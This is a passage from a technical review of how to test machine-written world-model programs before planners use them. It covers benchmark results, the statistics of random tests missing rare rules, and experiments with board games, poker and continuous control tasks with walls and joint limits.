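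Verification still scored higher with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At xhigh reasoning effort, verification scored 98.97 and finished all 183 levels, while the textual variant scored 92.34 and left five unfinished. At maximum effort, both finished every level, with verification scoring 98.77 and the textual variant 95.97. The textual variant took 10,111 actions, 41 per cent fewer than the human baseline. The verification variant took 7,758, but at more than three times the textual variant's token cost. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the games became public, so the model may have been trained on them.

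Later results make memorisation a less likely explanation for such high scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games when the system preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and 62.7 per cent when the model can keep only notes. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Because these top scores are so close to the maximum, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show much about what a replay test adds for the strongest models.

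### Control tasks with walls and joints

*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) reports both prediction error and planning success for the same programs. The system converts recordings of a task into lists of objects and positions, then asks a language model for six programs that use different physical laws. An optimiser fits the numerical constants in each program. The system keeps the program with the smallest error when predicting five steps ahead on held-out recordings.

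There are four simulated tasks. In Two-room, a point has to get through a door in a wall. In Reacher, a two-link arm has to touch a target. In Cube, the agent picks up and places a block, and in PushT it pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

In the first three tasks, programs with lower held-out error tended to plan better. Among the six candidates from the language model Qwen3.5, the program with the lowest error also planned best in each of these tasks. The relationship was weak in PushT, where none of the six programs modelled how a push moves the block, so choosing the most accurate one could not help.

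The relationship in Two-room also hid a fault shared by 48 candidate programs from three language models, which all left out the wall. Bai and Xiong placed the agent beside the wall, away from the door, and pushed it into the wall for five steps. The real simulator blocked every push, but 43 of the programs let the agent pass through every time. Of the other five, one never moved the agent, and four moved it towards the goal whatever the action was. Only 21 of the 892 training steps touched the wall, so leaving it out added little to the error.

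Planning in Two-room still succeeded about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent with the true simulator, so the missing wall lowered the success rate by at most about six percentage points from these starting positions. The same programs could have scored much worse if more of the starting positions had required a detour around the wall.

In Reacher, a similarly rare omission did more damage. Two programs used the same law of motion with nearly identical constants, but only one stopped the elbow at its joint limit. Removing the limit from that program cut its success to 82.8 per cent, while adding it to the other raised its success to the level of the true simulator. Without the limit, the planner could choose angles that the arm cannot reach. The held-out error barely changed because the recordings seldom reached the limit.

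Bai and Xiong exposed the fault with a stress test that ran each program for ten steps under extreme, constant actions, starting from 40 recorded states. The programs that respected the limit planned successfully 98 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 86 per cent for those that violated it.

They also collected a wider set of 13 programs per task, including revised versions. In Reacher and Cube, held-out error separated broken programs from working ones but barely predicted which working programs planned better. The rank correlation between error and success, which would be −1 if lower error always meant better planning, was −0.15 among 11 working Reacher programs and zero among seven working Cube programs. In Reacher, the program with the lowest error succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, while the best unrevised program succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time.

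The earlier PushT result reversed among eight programs that modeled contact, seven of them revised and one written by hand. For these programs, the correlation between error and planning success was −0.90. Once the programs included contact, the important mechanism in this task, the error measured how well they modeled it.

Even then, planning success depended on how the error was averaged. The bottom bar of the T accounted for 87 per cent of held-out contacts, but the agent has to push the rarely touched sides to rotate the block. Planning success averaged 45.9 per cent across three runs when the language model revised its programs using the average error over all steps, and 80.0 per cent when each face counted equally.

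In a check that takes less work, Bai and Xiong reversed the action or set it to zero, and looked at whether the prediction changed. Of 72 programs produced by their reimplementations of six earlier methods, 27 failed to load, crashed or ignored the action. A planner can't choose between actions if the model predicts the same outcome for all of them. Planning scores also need a baseline, because some of these programs still appeared to do well at Cube, where a program that predicts no change succeeds 69.2 per cent of the time. It succeeds that often because the planner's default is a ready-made movement towards the goal.

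### Checking the branches that were not played

Recordings normally show only what followed the action taken. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation with an Atari emulator that can return to a saved state. At each decision, they hold every candidate action for 8 frames (16 in the game Skiing), once in the machine-written program and once in the emulator. A prediction counts as correct only if the player ends up at exactly the same pixel position in both. The test ignores the positions of enemies and other objects.

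Replay can overstate a program's accuracy when it uses the same recordings the program was written from. On those recordings, the prediction for the recorded action was right 67 per cent of the time in Alien and 51 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge. On new random play, both figures fell to 16 per cent. Accuracy fell from 100 to 69 per cent in Skiing, but only from 100 to 98 per cent in Assault.

Dong and colleagues then gave the predictions to language-model planners, which chose the actions. The predictions came from their own programs, a language model predicting directly, or PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs. In 44 of 56 comparisons using the same game and planner, the source with more accurate predictions for the chosen actions did at least as well in the game. They take this as confirmation that accuracy is a useful proxy for planning success.

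The breakdown is less convincing, because the more accurate source won 16 comparisons, lost 12 and tied 28, which could easily be chance. In Alien, where the player collects eggs, one planner collected 3 eggs with predictions that were right 79 per cent of the time, and 13 with predictions that were never exactly right.

Dong and colleagues also gave the planners perfect predictions, taken from the emulator itself, but these did not reliably help either. Across 20 combinations of game and planner, the machine-written program led to a better outcome than the emulator in seven, a worse one in four and the same one in nine. Each outcome came from a single run, so luck plays a large part. The planners were also weak, because they saw only the result of holding one action and did not search over sequences of actions. In Skiing, holding left for 16 frames turns the skier so far that the descent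 almost stops, and predicting this accurately gives a planner little information about how to steer with short turns. These experiments are good evidence about the programs' accuracy, but they don't show how much accuracy matters to a capable search algorithm.

### How far accuracy can stand in for planning success

Neural world models show a similar levelling-off. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance in JEPA*, Cheung and He (2026) tracked a model through training that predicts in a compressed representation of the scene. The first pass through the training data improved its one-step accuracy by 32 per cent and its planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, accuracy improved by a further 15 per cent, but its correlation with planning success was almost zero (−0.010). Success on the least familiar cases started at 80 per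 cent and stayed flat, so planning still had room to improve.

The distance to the goal can reverse the ranking. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a neural model on a two-room task. For nearby goals, success rose from 78 to 84 to 94 per cent as one-step error fell. For distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded 54 per cent of the time, and the two more accurate ones 12 and 20 per cent. The cause is uncertain because there were only three versions, and they also differed in how much history they used.

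Together, these results support using accuracy to reject plainly broken programs, but they give much less reason to use it to choose between working programs or to decide that one is safe to plan with. Once a program handles common situations correctly, most of its remaining faults lie in rare ones, which barely affect average accuracy. How much such a fault matters depends on the task and on which situations the planner encounters. The missing wall and the missing elbow limit both barely raised the error, but the missing elbow limit harmed planning far more. In an extreme case, Aguilar Martín constructed a hidden-information game in which a faulty inference function passed all 8,156 checks and the planner using it lost every game.

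An acceptance test can recover some of the lost information by reporting accuracy separately for each action and each kind of event, with the number of recorded steps behind each figure. In Two-room, that report would have shown 21 steps of wall contact. A tester could then have seen how little the overall score reflected the program's accuracy at the wall, and steered the agent into the wall before letting a planner use the program.

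## What a sample of random play can rule out

The Two-room recordings contained 21 steps of wall contact, but a sample may contain no example of a rule, and a program that leaves the rule out can then score 100 per cent. The chance of this depends on how often random play triggers the rule and how many play-throughs the test contains.

### The chance of missing a rule

Let *r*, the rule's rarity, be the probability that one random play-through triggers it, so a lower *r* means a rarer rule. Take a program that omits this rule and is right about everything else. One random play-through fails to trigger the rule with probability 1 − r. If the test uses N independent play-throughs, the chance that none of them triggers it is

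(1 − r)ᴺ,

or roughly e⁻ʳᴺ when r is small. The program passes in exactly these cases.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín applies the formula to code world models. The main example is a rule with r = 0.0253, which random play triggers about once in 40 games. A test of 40 games misses this rule more than a third of the time, since 0.9747⁴⁰ is 0.36. For a 95 per cent chance of catching it, N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9747, or 117 games. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent detection takes 3/r games and 99 per cent takes 4.6/r. Five recorded games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss this rule 88 per cent of the time.

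Only independent play-throughs count towards N. Forty games may contain more than a thousand steps, but a rule that applies at the end of a game has just 40 chances to appear. Lehrach and colleagues' held-out test had 10,000 steps, but they all came from 100 games, so N was at most 100. Running the same games again after each repair does not increase N.

Aguilar Martín notes in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a follow-up to the first study, that this problem is familiar from statistical model checking. Engineers using that method simulate a system many times and apply a statistical test to the results, and their sample also has to grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the event.

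A better language model doesn't change the formula. If the sample never triggers a rule, programs with and without it give the same answers on every recorded step, so they get the same score. A language model may still include the rule because the rules text mentions it or similar games have one, but the test can't show whether that guess is right.

### What a passed test certifies

To use the formula, a tester has to know *r*, which is hard to estimate for a rule nobody knows is missing. A closely related argument covers all the program's faults together, known or not.

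Let μ, the error mass, be the probability that one random play-through meets at least one situation in which the program is wrong. If μ is larger than some number ε, the program passes N games with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). Now set ε = ln(1/δ)/N. A program with an error mass above ε then passes with probability at most δ. So when a program passes, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that

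μ ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a program that passes 40 games has an error mass of at most 7.5 per cent, and one that passes 2,000 has at most 0.15 per cent. These bounds don't depend on the size of the game. Aguilar Martín proves the result for the inference functions of card games. The argument also applies to the rest of the program, provided the test detects every wrong answer that occurs during play.

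The confidence level describes the test. It means that at most 5 per cent of the programs with a larger error mass will pass. If a language model produces only bad programs and a tester tries enough of them, some will pass, and all of those will be bad.

The certificate also requires that the program was final before anyone drew the test games. A repair loop that uses those games breaks this condition. Aguilar Martín gives a version that allows for this by covering every program the loop could have produced. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs of at most L bits. Each bad one passes with probability at most e^(−εN), so the chance that any bad program passes is at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ times that. Setting this to δ gives

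μ ≤ ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

For a program of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, the numerator is 6,935. The bound is still above 1 after 6,900 games, so a test of 40 games certifies nothing. Certifying an error mass of at most 1 per cent takes nearly 700,000 games if the repair loop used them, and 300 if it didn't.

This bound assumes the worst case for the repair loop, so a program that passes on reused data may still be very good. Most of the programs in the ten-game experiment lost little accuracy on fresh games. But a tester can get a much stronger guarantee by generating a few hundred new games after the last repair, which takes little effort when the true game is available as software.

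### From random play to a planner's play

Both versions limit how often random players run into the program's errors. A planner can run into them far more often.

Suppose no decision in a game offers more than *b* options, and the players make at most *d* decisions in total. Random players follow any particular line of play with a probability of at least 1/bᵈ, leaving aside dice and shuffles, which are the same for everyone. Skilled players may follow that line every time. They can therefore meet the program's errors up to bᵈ times as often as random players do, and the certificate for their games is bᵈ times weaker:

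μ(skilled play) ≤ bᵈ · ln(1/δ) / N.

Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards, has b = 2 and d = 3. If an inference function passes 80 fresh random games, its error mass under random play is at most 3.7 per cent. The bound for skilled play is larger by a factor of bᵈ = 8, which makes it 30 per cent. Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting, with b = 3 and d = 8, so the factor is 6,561. Even if the function passes 8,000 games, the bound for skilled play is above 1, so it is uninformative. In connect four, with seven columns and 42 squares, the factor is about 10³⁵.

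The factor is a worst case, and most games stay well below it. No better general formula exists, though, because the hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín constructed comes close to that worst case. The bound covers only situations that arise in actual play, whereas a planner also queries the model about many hypothetical ones.

### A tiebreak at the move limit

To test whether omitting a rule leads to lost games, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that planners trigger often and random players seldom trigger. Aguilar Martín started with the generalised chess of Lehrach and colleagues, in which each side has a general, infantry and cavalry on a 5 × 5 board. A player wins by capturing the enemy general, and in the original game it is a draw if neither side has done so after 100 moves. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces at the move limit.

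Random players usually lose a general long before the limit. Of 3,000 random games, 5.2 per cent reached it, and the tiebreak decided 76, which gives r = 0.0253. Planners protect their generals better, so their games last longer. Aguilar Martín's estimate that the tiebreak decides about half of competent games looks too high, because the tiebreak can only decide games that reach the limit, and it leaves those with equal pieces drawn. In one measurement, made without the tiebreak, 43 per cent of games between planners reached the limit. In another, with 120 games and a weaker search, 27.5 per cent did. Still, planners reached the limit at least four times as often as random players in both measurements.

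The cleanest comparison uses a hand-made model that is exact except for a missing tiebreak. A planner using this model played against a planner using the true rules, and the true rules decided the results. Both ran 600 simulations per move. For the baseline, two planners with the true rules played each other. Each matchup had 2,400 games, and the win rate counts a draw as half a win.

The planner without the tiebreak had a win rate of 0.404, compared with 0.495 in the baseline, so planning on the faulty model instead of the true rules lowered the win rate by 0.091. The games came in 20 batches, each with its own random seed. Treating each batch as one observation gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.065 to 0.117 for the drop. Two batches showed no drop, and the largest drop was 0.19.

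Aguilar Martín then repeated the experiment with machine-written programs. In each of 20 runs, GPT-5.4-mini received the rules text without the tiebreak, along with about 40 random games played under the full rules. It had up to five attempts to repair its program, and the same games served as the acceptance test. As a control, the model wrote 20 programs from the complete rules text.

| Planner's model | Accepted | Win rate | Play cost (95% interval) |
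|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 0.495 | – |
| Hand-made, without the tiebreak | – | 0.404 | 0.091 (0.065–0.117) |
| Machine-written, tiebreak missing from the text | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 (0.135–0.173) |
| Machine-written, complete text | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 (0.000–0.047) |

The results were consistent with the formula. In ten of the 20 runs, the tiebreak decided at least one of the recorded games, and the test rejected all ten programs. In the other ten, the tiebreak decided none of the recorded games. The test accepted nine of those programs and rejected the tenth for an unrelated mistake. The formula predicts about seven such samples, and chance would produce ten or more about one time in seven.

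All nine accepted programs led to worse play than the true rules, by 0.11 to 0.19. Their average shortfall was 0.154, clearly larger than the hand-made model's 0.091. Aguilar Martín suggests that they contained other flaws. This is plausible, but the control programs had a shortfall of only 0.024, and adding that to 0.091 gives 0.115, still below 0.154. Something else seems to have gone wrong when the rules text and the task were incomplete, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

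### How 98 per cent accuracy hides the fault

Aguilar Martín also checked how often the accepted programs agreed with the true rules on positions from planners' games. The programs were right at least 98 per cent of the time on positions from their own planner's games. The check found no errors on positions from games between planners with the true rules.

A program without the tiebreak is wrong about only the last position of a game, and only if the game reaches the limit with unequal pieces. Even if every game lasted 100 moves and the program gave the wrong result every time, it would still get 99 per cent of positions right. Most games end earlier, and well-matched planners tend to finish with equal pieces, so the share of wrong positions is even smaller.

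A planner passes the result of each simulated game back to every move that led there, rather than averaging over positions in this way. One wrong result at the end can therefore distort many earlier decisions. Twenty moves before the limit, the program still predicts each next position correctly, and an accuracy test marks those predictions as right. But the planner scores the game as a draw when it is a piece behind and about to lose, so it has no reason to win the piece back. When it is ahead, it has no reason to avoid an even trade or to play for time.

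Reporting accuracy separately for each way a game can end would have exposed the problem only if the sample contained a game that the tiebreak decided. Otherwise, the report would at least have shown zero games with that ending, provided the tester knew to list it.

### Expected harm

A rule does harm if the test misses it and the planner then plays worse without it. Multiplying the two factors gives Aguilar Martín's formula:

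expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

For the hand-made model and a test of 40 games, this is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.03 of a game.

Aguilar Martín varied the move limit to see how the harm changes with the rarity of the tiebreak. Raising the limit makes the tiebreak rarer in random play. The table gives the expected harm for tests of 20, 40 and 80 games.

| Move limit | Rarity r | Harm, N = 20 | Harm, N = 40 | Harm, N = 80 |
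|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.337 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 40 | 0.208 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 60 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 0.011 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

The harm stays near zero while the rule is common, rises steeply once r falls below about 2/N, and levels off at the full loss in play. Doubling the test from 40 to 80 games removes about two thirds of the harm when games are limited to 100 moves, but only a quarter when the limit is 140.

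Only part of this curve comes from measurement. Aguilar Martín measured the rarity at each limit with 3,000 random games, but used a play cost of 0.12 throughout. With the more precise figure of 0.091, every entry would be about a quarter lower. The curve also assumes that the play cost is the same at every limit. A smaller run at a limit of 30 moves gave 0.112, which is consistent with that assumption, and so is the share of games that reach the limit. As the limit rose from 30 to 60 to 100 moves, that share fell from 44 to 13 to 7 per cent for random play and rose from 18 to 24 to 28 per cent for planners. With 120 games at each limit, the rise for planners could be chance.

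For machine-written programs, the play cost in the formula has to be the average over the programs the test accepts, as Aguilar Martín points out in the follow-up. In the 20 runs, the test accepted 45 per cent of the programs, and their average play cost was 0.154, which gives an estimated expected harm of 0.07 per run. That is twice the estimate from the hand-made model, partly because more samples than expected missed the rule and partly because the accepted programs played worse.

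The formula also assumes that the program is tested only once. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín had the pipeline draw 120 new random games after every repair. A single batch of that size misses the tiebreak only 4.6 per cent of the time. But the loop stops at the first batch the program passes, so each new batch gives a program without the tiebreak rule another chance to be accepted. With up to seven batches, the chance that at least one lacks the tiebreak is 28 per cent. The pipeline accepted a program without the rule in 6 of 20 runs with the smaller language model and 3 of 20 with the larger.

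A single held-out test does better. If 40 games are used to write the program and 40 new ones to test it, the tiebreak is absent from both samples with probability 0.9747⁸⁰, or 13 per cent. Aguilar Martín shows that the chance of accepting a program without the rule is at least this high, because a language model may miss a rule even when the recordings contain it, as GPT-5.4-mini did here. Such a program then has to pass only the second 40 games.

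A program that omits two rules passes only if neither rule comes up in the sample. Multiplying the two miss probabilities gives the chance of passing only if the rules trigger independently, which they often don't. For two rules as rare as the tiebreak and a test of 40 games, that chance is between 13 and 36 per cent, depending on how often both rules come up in the same game.

How much the missing rule hurts play depends on the opponent. The opponent here was a planner with the true rules and the same amount of search, but no information that the other side was missing a rule. An opponent designed to exploit the gap could aim to reach the move limit with an extra piece and win more often.

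### Games where random play was enough

Aguilar Martín looked for the same effect in several other games and mostly did not find it. These results matter as much as the one from the army game because they show what must be true of a game for a random test to fail.

In one set of experiments, two small OpenAI models wrote programs from complete rules for three games: tic-tac-toe on a 6 × 6 board, the army game without the tiebreak, and Trike, an abstract game in which players move a shared pawn until it has nowhere to go. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed a test of 40 random games. Aguilar Martín then compared each accepted program's accuracy on random games with its accuracy on positions from games played by a planner using that program. The largest drop was 0.8 percentage points in the army game and no more than 0.1 points in the other two. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a comparison over every reachable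 position found no mistake that could affect a planner.

When the language models wrote programs without the rules text, the test rejected all ten programs for the army game and Trike. It accepted two of five for the larger tic-tac-toe, and both were correct. So in these games the test separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

This evidence is limited because the programs were written from complete rules text, so there was no omitted rule for the test to miss. The comparison also counts positions, a measure that failed to reveal the missing tiebreak. A decisive fault might cause a drop no larger than the 0.8 points seen in the army game. The control in the tiebreak experiment is better evidence because it measured play. All 20 programs written from the complete text passed, and planners using them played nearly as well as planners using the true rules.

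The search for a harmful rule also failed in connect four. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules there and one in the army game, and measured how much not knowing each rule changed a planner's performance. The formula gives the values in the last column.

| Extra rule | Random games it decides | Effect on play | Chance that 40 games miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four: last to move on a full board wins | 0% | none | about 100% |
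| Connect four: four in a row through a corner loses | 3% | weak | 30% |
| Connect four: filling the top of the centre column wins | 12% | strong | 0.6% |
| Connect four: three in a vertical row in the centre wins | 23% | strong | 0.003% |
| Connect four: a 2 × 2 square wins | 38% | strong | below 0.001% |
| Army game: infantry reaching the far side wins | 75% | strong | below 0.001% |

The only rules rare enough for a small random test to miss were ones that made little difference to play. Aguilar Martín attributes this to the small board, where random players also stumble into the patterns a planner can force. Connect four games also last about as long under random play as under skilled play, so there is no late stage that only good players reach. Six hand-picked rules can't establish a general law, but they show that rarity alone doesn't make a rule dangerous.

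The poker results come closer to proof. In poker, an information set is everything a player knows when making a decision: their own card, any shared card and the bets so far. The inference function has to give the right set of possible hidden cards for each information set. If one random game reaches information set *i* with probability πᵢ, N games all miss it with probability (1 − πᵢ)ᴺ. The sum of these probabilities over all information sets is an upper limit on the chance that the test misses at least one.

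Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, and random play reaches even the rarest in one game out of 12. Sixty-six games are enough to visit all of them with 95 per cent probability. Aguilar Martín's test used 80, which leaves at most a 0.3 per cent chance of missing one, so an inference function with any mistake would almost certainly fail. If the test visits all 12, a planner can't reach an information set that wasn't checked, and the bᵈ factor no longer matters.

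Leduc poker has 576 information sets, and random play reaches the rarest about once in 2,900 games. Visiting all of them with 95 per cent probability takes about 27,000 random games. The test had 8,000, so it gives no guarantee for the whole game. Coverage is better for the part that planners use. In 200 games between planners, Aguilar Martín found 146 information sets, and the chance that 8,000 random games miss any of these is at most 2.7 per cent. A planner could still reach others that didn't come up in those 200 games.

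To check that the result didn't depend on one planner, Aguilar Martín also computed a strategy close to equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing strategy. Only about 0.013 per cent of its decisions would fall on information sets that 8,000 random games are likely to miss.

Leduc may be too short a game to reveal gaps in random play's coverage, so Aguilar Martín allowed more raises per round, which makes the betting sequences longer. Random play still covered every information set that planners visited with up to four raises, and missed 5 of 396 visits with six. Long betting sequences arise when both players keep raising, which random players do more readily than good ones. Good players more often fold or call, so they stay in the part of the game that random play covers best. In the army game, by contrast, good players survive into a stage that random players seldom reach.

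A test that covers everything is reliable, but a program can be right without such a test. The five games of Leduc poker that Lehrach and colleagues recorded can have covered only a small part of the game, yet the resulting inference function got every held-out case right, because the rules text supplied the information missing from the recordings.

### When random testing suffices

A random test is enough when everything that good play depends on also turns up in random play with a probability well above 3/N. In a game as small as Kuhn poker, a tester can verify this by listing every situation. In larger games, a tester can quickly look for signs of trouble by comparing random games with games between planners. If they differ greatly in length or in how they end, as they do in the army game, a random sample is probably a poor test of the situations that decide games between good players.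 Similar lengths are weaker evidence that a random test is enough, because a rare rule can also apply in the middle of a game.

Running more random games helps only up to a point. Simulated board games take little compute, so it is easy to run 3,000 of them, which is enough for a rule with r = 0.001. But each extra decision that random players have to get right by luck divides r by the number of options. If a rule applies only after ten such decisions with three options each, random play triggers it on average once in 59,049 games, and a 95 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 177,000 games.

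The miss probability and the certificate are mathematical results that hold for any environment in which the play-throughs are independent. How much a missed rule harms play has to be measured, and there is little evidence from board games. It comes from one rule on a 5 × 5 board, chosen because it was likely to cause trouble, with one kind of planner and mostly one small language model. The experiment proves that a program can pass the test and still lose games, but it doesn't show how many real games contain a rule like the tiebreak. The backgammon program of Lehrach and colleagues may be a natural case, but its heavy losses could equally come from a different kind of fault.

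## Missing walls and stops in continuous control

A program for a board game either predicts the next position correctly or it doesn't. A cart's position and speed are continuous, and two good simulations of the cart may differ in the sixth decimal place because they round numbers or advance time differently. Measurements of a real cart also contain noise. A test of a continuous model therefore counts a prediction as correct if it lies within a tolerance ε of the recorded value, and the tester has to choose ε.

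Continuity also seems to make a model's errors easier to find. If a small change in the state causes only a small change in what happens next, a model that is badly wrong at one point must also be wrong at nearby points, so a test doesn't have to hit the error exactly. Aguilar Martín's follow-up study, from August 2026, measures this advantage and shows that a missing wall removes it.

### How small a smooth error can be

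A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. Let *f* be the true dynamics and *f̂* the model, and suppose both have Lipschitz constant L. A state consists of *d* numbers and an action of *m* numbers, so each query to the model is a point in d + m dimensions. Distances and errors both mean the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose the model has an error of η > ε at one of these points.

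As we move away from that point, the true outcome and the predicted one can each change by at most L per unit of distance. The gap between them can therefore shrink by at most 2L per unit, so it stays above ε for a distance of at least (η − ε)/2L in every direction. The points within that distance form a cube with sides of (η − ε)/L. The region where the model fails the test therefore has a volume of at least

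((η − ε) / L)ᵈ⁺ᵐ.

If the point is near the limit of the allowed actions, the limit cuts off part of the cube, but never more than half in the experiments below.

The cart in the study has a state made up of position and speed, and its action is a single thrust, so d + m = 3. Away from any wall, it has L = 1.27. If the model is no rougher than that, an error of 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.01 takes up a cube with a volume of at least (0.49/1.27)³, or 0.057. After one step of random play, the possible combinations of position, speed and next thrust are spread evenly over a volume of 1.2. If the cube lies inside that volume, one random play-through has at least a 4.8 per cent chance of landing in it at that step alone, and the chance that 40 play-throughs all miss it is at most 14 per cent. The same error could fit in a cube 0.01 wide only if L were at least 49, almost 40 times the cart's value.

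The dynamics at a wall have no finite L. If two carts move at speed 5, and one reaches the wall in the next step while the other ends the step just short of it, the first then has speed 0 and the second still has a speed of about 5, however close together they started. The argument about the shrinking gap therefore fails, and an error can end abruptly at the wall. A program that omits the wall can use exactly the right equations everywhere else and so make no error until the cart reaches the wall.

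This exemption covers only jumps. A motor that stops responding above its maximum thrust produces a kink in the dynamics, but L is still finite, so the bound applies.

Smooth models behave differently from programs on the same data. Aguilar Martín fitted a linear model to 3,200 recorded steps of the cart. The largest error away from the wall was about 10⁻¹⁴ when the recordings contained no wall contact, but rose to 0.012 when they contained four contacts, because the fit spread the wall's effect over the whole track. The model fitted with those contacts still predicted that the cart would pass through the wall, and it failed the test even at a tolerance of 0.01. A program can add a wall with one condition and leave everything else unchanged.

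### A cart with a reward behind the wall

To measure the harm, the study uses a cart on a track. With the wall at position 8, its dynamics are:

```python
def step(state, a):
    x, v = state                      # position and speed
    a = max(-1, min(1, a))            # limit the thrust
    v = v + 0.1 * (3 * a - 0.3 * v)   # thrust minus drag
    x = x + 0.1 * v
    if x >= 8:                        # the wall
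        return (8, 0)
    return (x, v)
```

The wall-blind model is the same function without the two lines for the wall. The cart earns about 0.3 per step to the left of −6 and about 1 per step to the right of 12, but the wall prevents it from reaching the region to the right of 12. It starts at rest near 0, and an episode lasts 80 steps.

The planner uses model-predictive control and compares about 200 sequences of 40 actions at every step. Play cost has a slightly different scale here than in the board games:

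play cost = (J_true − J_blind) / (J_true − J_random),

where each J is the average total reward in the true environment, for a planner with the true rules, a planner with the wall-blind model, and random actions. A play cost of 0 means that omitting the wall did no harm, and 1 means that the planner did no better than random actions on average.

The planner with the true rules earned 17.77 regardless of where the wall was, and random actions earned 0.53. Expected harm is again the loss during play times the chance that N random play-throughs all miss the wall.

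| Wall at | Rarity r | Wall-blind return | Play cost | Harm, N = 20 | Harm, N = 40 | Harm, N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3168 | 0.00 | 1.031 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.1352 | 0.00 | 1.031 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.0439 | 0.00 | 1.031 | 0.420 | 0.171 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.02 | 1.030 | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.94 | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.804 |

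With the wall at 8, random play touches it about once in 88 play-throughs. The expected harm for a test of 40 play-throughs is 0.65, or about two thirds of the most the planner could gain over random actions.

The wall-blind planner hit the wall in every episode and stayed there. Over the first 40 steps, its model predicts a return of 8.31 for driving right and 5.70 for driving left, so it drives right. At the wall, the true environment sets the cart's state to (8, 0). The planner searches again from that state, and its model predicts that full thrust will take the cart to 8.03 in one step and then on to the large reward, four units away. The real reward on the left is 14 units away, so the planner thrusts right again. The cart stays at 8, and the next search starts from the same state. Thrusting left would free the cart at any time. Each failed step contradicts the model's prediction, but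 the planner doesn't record the mismatch. Fencing off the point of contact at run time breaks the loop on this track.

The size of the loss depends on where the experiment puts the rewards. A cart stuck at the wall gets almost no reward, so the play cost is close to 1 for every wall position. Many obstacles, such as the wall with a door in Bai and Xiong's Two-room task, don't keep the planner from reaching the largest reward in the model.

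Recordings of skilled play would not have exposed this fault. The planner with the true rules drives left, and it never touched the wall in 20 episodes at any of the wall positions. In the army game, skilled players reached situations where the critical rule applied more often than random players did, but on the track they avoid the wall, and it affects them only through plans they consider and reject.

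### A pendulum and a field with two patches

The second system is a pendulum with a hard stop at a certain angle and a large reward beyond it. Gravity keeps random swings near the bottom, so they seldom reach the stop. With the stop at 1.4 radians, random play hits it in 2 per cent of play-throughs. The planner earned 20.08 with the true rules and 0.12 with a model that lacked the stop. The expected harm at N = 40 is 0.45. With the stop missing from its model, the planner again got stuck in every episode at all six angles tested.

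In the third system, a probe moves across a plane with two sticky circular patches. Its state consists of two numbers for position and two for velocity, and the action sets the direction of thrust. If a step would take the probe into a patch, the probe stays where it was and loses all its speed. A large reward lies behind the patches and a smaller one near the start. When its model left out the patches, the planner earned nothing in any of nine arrangements, whereas it earned about 18 to 21 with the true rules.

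A random test would usually catch a model that omits both patches, because random play runs into the nearer one in 9 to 25 per cent of play-throughs. It runs into the farther one in only about 1 per cent. To find the chance of missing both, a tester has to count the play-throughs that touch either patch. Multiplying the two chances of a miss gives the wrong answer, because the two events aren't independent. In one arrangement, 0.09 per cent of play-throughs touched both patches, where independence would give 0.19, because a probe that lost its speed at the near patch seldom reached the far one. After the near patch was moved two units further out, 0.13 per cent touched both, where independence would give 0.06, because a probe that reached the far patch had usually passed the near one.

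Extra dimensions make a boundary harder to find by chance. In *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice* (2026), the share of random play-throughs that touched an enclosed region was multiplied by 0.41 with each added dimension. With three more dimensions, it therefore takes about 14 times as many random play-throughs to find the region. A capable planner still reached it and had a play cost near 1 in up to six dimensions.

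A play cost above 1 suggests that the planner does worse than random actions. Aguilar Martín checked this with 100 paired episodes for each system and found that random actions were clearly better only in the patch field, where they scored higher in all 100 pairs. On the cart, random actions have the higher average only because a few lucky episodes reach the left-hand reward. The best of them earned 10.58, while the median was below 0.001, and the stuck planner scored higher in 86 of the 100 pairs. On the pendulum, the planner scored higher in 93. The check did confirm that the planner earns between 17 and 20 points less reward in each system than it would by planning with the true rules.

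### How the search reaches the error

Whether the missing wall affects the planner's choice depends on how the planner proposes action sequences. An obvious method is to draw every action independently at random, but on the cart those thrusts mostly cancel out. By the equations above, 40 of them typically move the cart less than 2 units, while full thrust held for 40 steps moves it about 17. No proposed plan then gets as far as the wall or the distant rewards, so the true model and the model without the wall rank all the plans alike.

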